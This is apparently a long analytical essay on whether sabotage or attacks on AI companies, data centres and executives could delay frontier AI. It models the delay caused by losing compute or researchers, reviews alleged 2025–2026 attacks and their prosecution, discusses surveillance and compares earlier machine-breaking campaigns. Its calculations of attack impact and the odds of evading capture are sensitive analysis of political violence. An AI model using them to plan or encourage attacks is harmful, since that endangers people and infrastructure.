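Some writers expect states to go further and threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that no great power would let a rival build AI far beyond human ability unopposed, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A state would therefore threaten to sabotage a rival's project, at first by covert interference and in the extreme by physical destruction. If each side believed the other's threats, neither would try to build such a system. The paper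 calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it.

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had already assessed the proposal to use such threats as a deterrent in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage anyway, and think the right precautions could turn this impulse into a stable form of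 deterrence.

If Mazarr is right, the two most powerful countries in the world could not count on stopping each other's AI by sabotage, and a group with no army has far fewer means of sabotage. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, sabotage might hold AI back, but only as a threat from a known government, which can say what would provoke it and hold off if the other side complies. A clandestine group can't offer that assurance, because its members are in hiding and nobody could be sure they would all stop.

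## How much delay the loss of hardware, people or a company would cause

A successful attack, though unlikely, would do immediate harm, but it would delay AI development only if nobody could make up the loss in time. How much would the loss of a company's chief executive, some of its researchers or a building full of chips delay AI development as a whole?

### Why others would take over the work

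In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky expects that if the head of Google DeepMind decided AI was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, Google would fire that person and appoint someone else. He also expects that if Google's founders shut down all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. It would be surprising if an attacker, who has no authority over the work, could stop more of it than the laboratory's head or the company's founders could.

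AI researchers are all working on parts of the same problem, and Yudkowsky thinks that if the one about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. The essay gives no evidence for "a few months", and the true figure must vary a lot from one idea to another.

If a government ruined one AI company, the company's chips would soon be back in use. Its rivals would also buy the chips it had planned to buy, and Nvidia would still sell everything it made. The market in 2026 supports this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent an entire data centre from a rival, xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The data centre has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing AI hardware. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for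 it and part of another. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent during 2026, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

A data centre's location also matters little in this argument. When politicians asked Yudkowsky about their proposed national ban on new data centres, he replied that an AI could take your job, or kill you, just as easily from a data centre in another country. The politicians later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar laws.

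Yudkowsky concludes that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would give less than 5 percent more time. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people working in parallel, so removing some of them slows it by less than their share. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, similarly estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other kinds of work and on compute for experiments and training.

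It's possible to put a rough number on the 5 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If 5 percent of the labour were lost and not replaced, software progress would slow by 2.8 percent, and two years' work would take about three weeks longer. If 5 percent of the research compute were lost as well, progress would slow by 5 percent and the work would take 5.3 percent longer, slightly more than Yudkowsky's limit. But software accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, so the total delay would be 3 or 4 percent. That is within Yudkowsky's limit, though by a smaller margin than the comparison with pregnancy suggests.

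### The arithmetic of lost hardware

Chips destroyed in an attack could not pass to another owner. Manufacturers would have to replace them, and how long that took would depend on how fast the world's stock of chips was growing.

Say that total AI compute grows *g*-fold a year, a fraction *f* of it disappears, and the remainder keeps growing at the same rate. The stock is back at its old level when (1 − *f*) × *g*^*t* = 1, which gives

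t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g) years

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. With *g* = 3, losing 5 percent of it would cause a delay of about 17 days. Losing half, which is far beyond any non-state attack on record, would cause one of a little over seven and a half months.

Growth seems to have slowed since then. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a more recent Epoch AI estimate, puts the growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, which makes the delays slightly longer. (The average since 2022, by Epoch AI's count of chip sales, is about 3.3-fold.)

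| Share of the world's AI compute lost | g = 3 | g = 2.6 | g = 2.6, new chips arriving as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 days | 20 days | 19 days |
| 25% | 3.1 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 8.7 months | 5.1 months |

The formula above assumes that the remaining stock grows by the same multiple as before, so a world that lost half its chips would also add only half as many new ones. That might be right if companies could pay for new chips only out of what the old ones earned. The last column assumes instead that factories deliver everything they had planned to. Returning to the level before the loss would then take ln(1 + *f*)/ln(*g*), and the delay would shrink over time as the loss became a smaller share of the total. After losing half its compute, the world would be about 2.2 months late in reaching the level it had expected one year after the loss, and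 about 27 days late in reaching the level it had expected after two years.

Replacement chips arrive quickly. Five percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was about a million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You).

Both versions of the formula assume that fabs keep running. If they stopped, the stock wouldn't recover until they restarted. The likelihood of such a stoppage depends on how concentrated chipmaking is. Even then, companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, as Epoch AI points out in discussing a possible slowdown in chip supply.

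The formula also treats the world's chips as one pool, but different companies own or rent them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If the missing 5 percent all came from a company of OpenAI's size, it would lose between a third and a half of its supply. That would be a disaster for the company, which would have to outbid other users for chips in a tight market. But it could still bid on most of the world's AI compute, and its rivals would have lost nothing. As with any loss to a single developer, this could delay AI as a whole by no more than that company's lead.

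### What hardware counts leave out

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier paper by Ho and others, which covered 2012 to 2023 and left out the later stages of training, found about threefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, measured how fast later models matched earlier ones with less compute and found 16-fold to 60-fold. The high figures are probably due in good part to a few models that used far more compute than they needed, which made it easy for later models to match them with much less.

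If algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year and the loss of hardware doesn't slow them down, the formula becomes

t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / (ln(g) + ln(a)) years

With *g* = 2.6 and *a* = 6, a loss of 5 percent causes a delay of one week, and a loss of half causes a delay of three months. The delay from losing half rises to four months if *a* is 3 and falls to less than two months if *a* is 60.

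Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid algorithmic progress. A hundred thousand H100s, roughly half a percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide, could do 10^26 operations in about a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. Developers need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers, but a single training run uses much less of the world's hardware than outsiders had assumed.

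This is awkward for supporters of a treaty as well as for saboteurs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since smaller training runs are easier to hide. A commenter replied that the disclosure covers most of the models, so the largest may have needed more compute, and that the important question for a treaty is how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

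Losing hardware would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. In the model Tadepalli uses, losing half the compute for experiments would slow software progress by about 27 percent for as long as the shortage lasted. Tadepalli also argues that growth in experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and sees this as a reason for regulations that restrict such compute.

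Many algorithmic improvements give most of their benefit only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might improve efficiency by a tenth in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A developer that lost hardware might therefore also lose some of the benefit of its algorithms. But halving a training run is a small change compared with a factor of 100,000, so the effect is probably modest. Losing half the world's compute would most likely cause a delay between the three months given by the combined formula and the nearly nine months given by the hardware-only one.

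Other developers would shorten the delay further. Epoch AI describes open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as not too far behind the best in quality. If every company ahead of them vanished, the frontier would fall back to their level and then start advancing again. Progress might be slower at first, because the followers would have to discover improvements that they could previously copy. Some of the strongest followers are in China, so a group that shut down every American laboratory would still have most of the work of halting frontier development left to do.

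### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The nearest thing to a real test came during a war, on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Online services failed across the Gulf. Payment firms, the ride-hailing company Careem and several large Emirati banks reported disruptions.

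Iran struck Amazon's sites again later in March and in early April. Amazon then said that restoring normal service in the Emirates would take several months, and urged customers to move their work to other regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Fire, water and failed cooling had added to the damage. An uneasy truce made starting repairs risky, and a shortage of chips could delay them. The formula leaves out these obstacles. A few weeks of world production might replace the chips in a ruined building, but the owner still has to obtain them and have somewhere to put them.

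Frontier AI development continued. Anthropic, which has Amazon as one of its main compute suppliers, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, then released Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Its compute spending rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of the year to nearly $10 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

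This is weak evidence about the effect of an attack on frontier AI itself, because nobody has shown that frontier developers trained models at the damaged sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the site in Bahrain because Amazon hosts American military work there, and Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Developers had also probably done most of the training for the April and June models before the strikes began, so only the later releases could have shown much effect.

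A small delay would have been undetectable anyway. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-week delay would lower it by about half a point, less than the margin of error on a single model's score, which is often a point or two either way. The strikes, which took a national military to carry out, do show that serious damage to a cloud company can disrupt a region for months while the leading AI companies keep growing.

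### Whether a short delay could still matter

The calculations so far treat people as interchangeable and every month as worth the same. Neither is quite true.

AI companies behave as though some researchers are hard to replace. In 2025 Meta's chief executive offered a few of them enormous pay packages. But Meta was trying to catch up with companies that already had such researchers, which suggests that losing them would hurt a company far more than the field. A few companies in the chip supply chain are harder to replace than any AI laboratory, though they are also among the richest and best protected. As AI does more of the research, the work should depend less on any one person, since a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow.

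The effect of a delay depends on when it happens. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models where Cotra works, as evidence that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to it. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that view, a month's delay in 2026 could matter far more than a month's delay in 2016.

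Anthropic evidently thinks that a few weeks can matter. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports that in late November the company put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks because of worries about AI improving itself. By the hardware formula with *g* = 2.6, the whole industry would fall six weeks behind if it lost about a tenth of the world's AI compute. So at least some of the delays in the table could be long enough to matter.

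Faster algorithmic progress would make each week of delay matter more, but it would also shorten the delay. If the pace doubled, so that efficiency rose 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, losing half the world's compute would delay development by less than two months instead of three.

An attacker would also have to recognise the critical moment, and most of the evidence for it is inside the companies. Even Cotra worked from a redacted public version of METR's report. The extra weeks would help only if somebody used them to make AI safer. Anthropic planned its pause and could decide what its researchers would do in the meantime, but researchers at a company that had just been attacked would probably spend the time on security and repairs.

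The effect of a delay also depends on which company is delayed. A developer with a lead can wait while it tests a model or negotiates with its rivals, at least until they catch up. An attack on that developer would use up some or all of its lead, and its closest rival might be less willing to wait.

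## How police, prosecutors and companies have dealt with attacks

Nobody has shown that an attack by a non-state group slowed frontier AI development, and few people have tried to show it. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), an article from the risk-analysis firm RANE, described only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure up to September 2025. It also predicted that AI would very likely feed existing extremist ideologies and give rise to new ones.

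The list has grown since then, but it is still short by the standards of American political violence. ISD, a research group that tracks extremism, identified 74 attacks and disrupted plots in 2025 (*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, 2026). The main cases involving AI since autumn 2025 are one alarm and four attacks, and it isn't clear that one of those attacks had anything to do with AI. McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, examines what the emergence of earlier terrorist causes suggests about this one.

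### One alarm and four attacks

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. WIRED reported that the company feared violence from a man who had helped found Stop AI, a small protest group. According to Stop AI's public statement, he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and his talk of giving up nonviolence had made the member fear he might get a weapon. The group had expelled him and told the police. When members found his home unlocked and empty, they also warned security staff at the large AI companies, although they knew of no specific threat.

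On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. CBS News reported that his child was at home and that a note outside the front door objected to data centres. Nobody was hurt. Police called the shooting isolated and targeted. The FBI joined the investigation, but investigators had not identified a suspect as of the April reports.

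Given the note, opposition to the data centre is the obvious motive, but whoever fired the shots may not have cared about AI, since many objections to data centres are purely local. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that a neighbourhood group set up to oppose the project condemned the violence and refused to let it define their movement.

Four days later, someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports the authorities' allegation that a 20-year-old man from Texas set fire to an outside gate at about four in the morning and fled on foot. Less than an hour later, he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill the people inside. Police arrested him there. The fire was small, and nobody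 was hurt at either place.

If the allegations are true, this is the clearest case of violence over AI itself. Investigators say the document the defendant carried discussed the danger of human extinction. His lawyers dispute what he intended, but not that he feared AI. At the May hearing, his public defender said he had been campaigning for peaceful measures against AI's dangers (Associated Press, 2026).

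The Arizona case is much harder to classify. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that a 23-year-old man allegedly broke into an electrical substation on 21 June and caused an explosion and a fire. He burned himself and called the emergency services. The damage was nearly $148,000, about what Anthropic spent on compute every two minutes in the third quarter of the year. The substation supplies a nearby data centre, which is presumably why discussions of anti-AI violence mention the case, but Rossmann gives no motive. People have attacked electrical equipment for many other reasons, so it would be a mistake to count this as an anti-AI attack unless evidence at the trial supports it.

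In September, vandals damaged two buildings in Montreal. One belongs to Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and the other to an AI company that the police did not name. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on reports by the Canadian broadcasters CBC and CTV, describes smashed windows and graffiti, less damage than its headline suggests. Police thought about ten people took part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman found nearby and released her without conditions.

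The graffiti leaves little doubt that AI was the motive in Montreal. But Mila was an odd target for anyone worried about human extinction, because it is mainly an academic institute and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control.

Little connects these cases. After the two in April, the Counter Extremism Project cautioned that they did not establish a unified movement, and the later ones do little to change that. They took place in four cities and involved different methods and, as far as anyone knows, different people. Montreal is the only case with good evidence that several people acted together.

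Threats are more common than attacks. The Soufan Center (2026) found that people are posting more direct threats against those they blame for AI, and against policymakers and companies involved in new data centres. It links some of this to wider hostility towards corporations, so a threat against an AI company may not be mainly about AI.

### What prosecutors have to prove

California has charged the Texas man with attempted arson and the attempted murder of both Altman and a security guard at the house. Those charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty to them. Federal prosecutors have also charged him with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten.

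The firebomb counts as a "firearm" because federal law, which requires owners to register certain weapons, defines the term to include destructive devices. The statutory wording in the Justice Department's criminal complaint (2026) covers incendiary devices as well as explosive ones. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the defendant knowingly had such a device and that it wasn't registered to him, but not that he meant to hurt anyone with it.

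The federal explosives charge may not cover attacks on executives' homes. The usual federal law on arson and bombing applies to property used in interstate or foreign commerce, or in an activity that affects it. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), which also involved a firebomb thrown at a house, the Supreme Court ruled that this did not include an owner-occupied home not used for business. The complaint against the Texas man states that OpenAI operates in interstate and foreign commerce, so the charge may have a firmer basis at the headquarters than at the house. The state's charges cover the house in any case.

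Attempted murder is harder to prove because it requires an intent to kill. The public defender called the case "a property crime at best" and said her client was having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She also accused prosecutors of trying to curry favour with Altman. California juries may consider evidence of mental illness when deciding whether a defendant actually formed the intent that a crime requires. A diagnosis wouldn't settle that question, because someone can be psychotic and still mean to kill.

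A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, Courthouse News reported. The defence replied that it had handed over what it meant to use and did not have to hand over more until 30 days before trial. The defence did disclose that the defendant had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and had more than one diagnosis.

By July, the court had heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, a California procedure in which a judge can suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, and can dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. His lawyer said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The judge set the preliminary hearing, originally due in May, for 19 August. At that hearing, prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

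Police also considered whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who, two days before the attack, had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of an accomplice, since a friend or relative who knew nothing of any plan might have made the same one. If someone did help him plan the attack, prosecutors could charge them both with conspiracy, and people would have to reconsider the view that he acted alone.

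The law may not treat the defendant as a terrorist. The federal prosecutor promised to do so only if the evidence about his motive supported it, although the Associated Press quoted the promise without that condition. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no general offence of that name, so prosecutors charge the underlying crimes, such as arson or murder, and may then ask for a longer sentence.

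Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a finding that someone committed a listed crime to influence or retaliate against a government generally raises the recommended range to at least 17 and a half years, even for a first offender. An attack meant only to frighten a company, or to kill a person whom the attacker blames for AI, might not qualify. Most attacks on the industry would raise the same uncertainty because AI companies are private, but an attacker who hoped to force governments to impose a ban would come much closer to meeting the definition.

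Prosecutors have more options against a group. In an unrelated case, the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Charges Four Members of Anti-Government Group with Terrorism Felonies* announced charges of providing material support to terrorists over an alleged plot to set off bombs in Southern California on New Year's Eve. The department described the group as far-left, anti-capitalist and anti-government. Material support can be money, equipment or people, and the law doesn't require a link to a foreign organisation. Prosecutors could bring the same charge against an anti-AI cell that was still preparing an attack.

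In the Arizona case, prosecutors have charged the defendant with five state felonies, for arson, burglary, criminal damage and two weapons offences. They haven't needed terrorism law, and none of the charges depends on what he thought of data centres. He is in custody on a $1 million bond, and his trial is set for 10 March 2027.

### What has stopped attackers so far

No published account credits an intelligence agency with discovering any of the four attacks in advance. In San Francisco, private guards and city police stopped the attacker after the first alleged attack and before he could carry out the second. In Arizona, injuries stopped the suspect.

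Ordinary policing has had mixed results. Two of the four attacks have led to charges, and each defendant was arrested on the day of the attack. The other two had led to no charges when the available reports appeared. So police won't necessarily catch someone who attacks the industry at once.

A campaign is much riskier for its members than a single attack, though. If police have a probability *p* of catching an attacker each time, the chance of getting through *n* attacks is

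(1 − p)^n

With *p* at 0.2, someone who attempted ten attacks would have an 11 percent chance of remaining free. With *p* at 0.5, the rate in these four cases, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Four cases are far too few to estimate *p*, and the formula doesn't account for either side learning from earlier attacks. Attackers may become more careful with practice. But each attack also gives investigators more evidence and gives targets more reason to protect themselves, so *p* could easily rise.

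Kaczynski was an exception, and lasted 17 years before his brother recognised his writing and went to the FBI.

Like other tips of that kind, Stop AI's warning in 2025 came from people who knew the suspect. Its members had seen the man's behaviour change and could tell an unusual remark from his normal way of talking, which no company or police force could have done from outside. Nobody can say whether the warning prevented anything. If it was a false alarm, it disrupted a company's day and publicly marked a troubled man as dangerous. The group evidently thought that staying silent would be a worse mistake.

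Companies have also spent more on protecting people. Meta's filings show that since 2023 it has given its chief executive $14 million a year, before tax, towards security for himself and his family, on top of the protection it pays for directly. Large AI companies are now hiring experts in national security and counter-terrorism, according to AlterNet, citing *The Guardian*. These measures do much more to protect the people concerned than to prevent delays in AI development.

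Long prison sentences probably deter some people. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, but both work only on someone who is weighing the consequences. A person in a psychotic episode may not be doing that, and someone convinced that AI will soon kill everybody might not care much about a long prison sentence. The threat of punishment should work better on the people around such a person, who would have to decide whether to lend a car or keep a secret.

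### How terrorist groups end

The best-known evidence on what defeats organised groups comes from *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It covers 648 groups active at some time between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 had ended, 136 had splintered, and 244 were still active.

| How the group ended | Share of the 268 that ended | Share of all 648 |
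|---|---|---|
| Joined the political process | 43% | 18% |
| Police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed its key members | 40% | 17% |
| Achieved its aims | 10% | 4% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% | 3% |

People who quote this study usually give the first column of percentages, which leaves out every group that had survived or splintered. The second column counts all the groups, so it gives a fairer idea of what policing achieved. Policing ended about one group in six over the period. Victory also looks rarer in this column, since only about 27 of the 648 groups won.

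Groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. The largest group in any of the recent anti-AI cases had about ten people, and they are accused only of vandalism.

Jones and Libicki found that police did better than armies because they stay in an area, know the people there and can recruit informants. A group that wanted to halt frontier AI would have to operate in several countries, and its members would be strangers in most of the places they worked. Any one police force might find it harder to see the whole group, but several forces would have the chance to arrest someone who could lead them to the other members.

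Groups were more likely to give up violence for politics when their aims were narrow, because a government could grant part of what they asked for. A government could offer a pause in training larger models, which politicians and chief executives already discuss openly, but not the collapse of industrial society. Someone tempted by violence to stop AI therefore has a political alternative that most anti-technology extremists lack, as long as governments listen to peaceful campaigners.

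But the RAND figures describe groups, and most of the recent suspects seem to have acted alone. Someone acting alone has no leaders to arrest and no organisation to bring into politics, and only people who know him could inform on him.

### Lone attackers and local officials

The campaign group PauseAI reviewed the Texas defendant's posts after his arrest. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and written about 34 messages, but had no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as ambiguous. Discord, which hosts the forum, banned him after the attack for what he had allegedly done elsewhere.

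It is easy to look back at the ambiguous message and think that somebody should have acted on it. The difficulty is that a very large number of people write such things and almost none of them attack anybody. If a share *b* of the people under observation will become violent, and a screening method correctly flags a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of everyone else, then the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

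s × b / (s × b + w × (1 − b))

Suppose that 100,000 people post angrily about AI and five of them will attack someone. These numbers are invented, and they probably make screening look easier than it is. A method that caught 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would be better than anything police have, but it would still flag about 1,000 harmless people along with four or five attackers. Officers would have to question or watch them all, and the attackers might do nothing suspicious during that time.

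A tip from a friend or colleague narrows the search to a much smaller group. If one in 20 of the people whose colleagues fear them is dangerous, the same method would be right about more than four in five of the people it flagged. Nobody knows the true proportion, but a warning like Stop AI's is likely to be far more useful to the police than a large collection of angry posts.

Local officials are harder to protect than chief executives, whose companies can pay for guards. A city councillor usually lives in an ordinary house and holds public meetings with the people who are angry. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe officials facing threats as opposition to data centers grows across the United States. Officials and their families have to live with these threats even if few are serious.

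Intimidation might also work better on a council than on an AI company. A few frightened members could change a close vote, and councillors who see a colleague attacked may decide not to stand again. It didn't work on Gibson, who said the day after the shooting that he still supported the data centre (Axios, *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*, 2026). If he had changed his mind, the developer could have looked for another site, so frightening councillors would mainly damage local democracy.

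### The dispute over surveillance

American agencies have responded partly by creating a category, "anti-tech extremism", for people they consider dangerous. WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. In *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, WIRED presents the reports as evidence of a national shift towards watching a "worryingly broad" range of people and activities.

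There is a reasonable case for such a category. The Counter Extremism Project argues that the April attacks exposed a threat that may be hard to recognise with existing counter-terrorism categories, because hostility to AI doesn't belong to any one ideology. If every police force files these cases under a different heading, nobody will notice a pattern. But such a broad category is also easy to abuse. Worrying about jobs, water or surveillance is normal, so an official who treated those worries as signs of a threat would end up suspecting most of the country.

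WIRED connects the reports to a wider change in policy under National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump signed in September 2025. The memorandum lists anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist beliefs as common threads in violent conduct, and directs agencies to investigate the violence and the networks behind it. WIRED describes it more broadly, as an instruction to the Justice Department to target anyone with those beliefs. Even under the memorandum's narrower wording, the list gives investigators a reason to start with what people think, and someone who criticises a trillion-dollar AI company could easily sound anti-capitalist.

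When prosecutors announced the charges in the Altman case, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that violence "cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement" about technology or anything else. The FBI promised to protect the country's "innovation leaders" and the companies that drive its economy. Critics of those companies might take this to mean that the government has sided with the industry, although the FBI would presumably also investigate an attack on a critic.

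US law limits when the government can punish speech or monitor people for it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to do so. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) requires prosecutors in a threat case to show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat. The FBI's guidelines forbid agents to monitor people solely for exercising their rights to speech and assembly, but agents can watch a group if they have some other purpose. Most people in an intelligence file never get the chance to challenge it in court.

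Companies can monitor activists more freely than the police can, because constitutional protections for speech restrict the government. A private security team can generally read activists' public posts and keep notes on who attends a protest without any suspicion of a crime. After the events of November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI would be negligent if its guards didn't know whom they had been warned about. Keeping files on people who have only voiced objections is harder to justify, particularly if the company then passes those files to an agency that would have needed a better reason to compile them.

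Lubrano and other researchers fear that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence, as repression seems to have done in the anti-nuclear movement. AlterNet quoted Lubrano as saying that governments had a chance to avoid the mistakes they made with other kinds of extremism, but that "something tells me that we're not off to a great start." There is no direct evidence yet that surveillance has turned any opponent of AI violent, and there are too few known cases to tell whether it has.

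Surveillance could do harm sooner by discouraging tips. Stop AI went to the police about one of its own founders, even though its members had been arrested at protests. An activist who expects a report to put the whole group under investigation may wait a few days before making it, or may only speak privately to the person they are worried about.

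## What earlier attacks on technologies achieved

The attacks on the AI industry are too few and too recent to show what a longer campaign could achieve. Opponents of other technologies have kept up violence for years, but none of the eight campaigns described here ended the technology it opposed. The Swing riots of 1830 came closest, and may have held back the threshing machine for years in the places where people rioted.

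### The Luddites

Luddism began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811, when stocking-makers started breaking knitting frames. They broke roughly a thousand in the first wave. Knitters had used such frames for two centuries and did not want to get rid of them. They objected to low pay and to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". *Engines of Mischief*, a chapter by the historian Adrian Randall, reproduces a letter from May 1812 in which the writer threatened a Gloucestershire clothier with fire and likewise complained that the people who worked the machines were badly paid.

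The Luddites in Yorkshire had an aim closer to stopping a technology. The croppers there, well-paid craftsmen who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, were about to lose their trade to the shearing frame. They had petitioned Parliament for a decade to enforce old laws that protected them, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809, according to *Who were the Luddites?*, a history sympathetic to the croppers. In 1812, Yorkshire Luddites attacked several mills and murdered a mill owner.

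The government made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Luddism had faded by then, though it flared up several more times before it ended in early 1817.

The knitters won some improvements in pay, but the croppers won nothing that lasted. In 1817 the croppers told Parliament that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire had grown from about 100 to more than 1,400 in eleven years. Within about a decade of the attacks, shearing frames had almost entirely replaced the croppers. The usual verdict is that "the machines won" (Project Syndicate, 2014). The frames might have spread even faster without the attacks, but nobody has measured the difference.

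A technology attacked in one place can survive by moving to another. In a late Luddite attack in 1816, more than 50 lace-making machines were destroyed at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved the business to Devon, where it prospered, and Loughborough lost the jobs. He had apparently bought the Devon mill already, so the attack may only have hurried the move.

### The Swing riots

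The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on the rioters' threatening letters. Voth and Caprettini count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines by the end of 1830. The rioters were farm workers and village craftsmen. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

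The rioters killed nobody. They also demanded higher wages, and many farmers agreed. The government was slow to respond but then sent in the army, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death. The authorities executed 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that the Swing rioters had been the most effective machine-breakers of all, because threshing machines never came back on the old scale. Voth and Caprettini tested this in the 2019 version of their paper. They looked for advertisements that mentioned threshing or mowing machines in eight sample years between 1832 and 1853, and counted the machines in each of 6,500 rural parishes. All of these parishes were within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, so that the comparison would be among corn-growing areas. Leaving out some of the controls, their model is

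machines after the riots = a + b × (distance to the nearest attack) + c × (machines before the riots)

If the riots had made no difference, *b* should be about zero. The estimate was clearly positive, so parishes further from an attack had more machines afterwards. The 42 percent difference between a parish at an average distance and one where rioters had attacked comes from this estimate.

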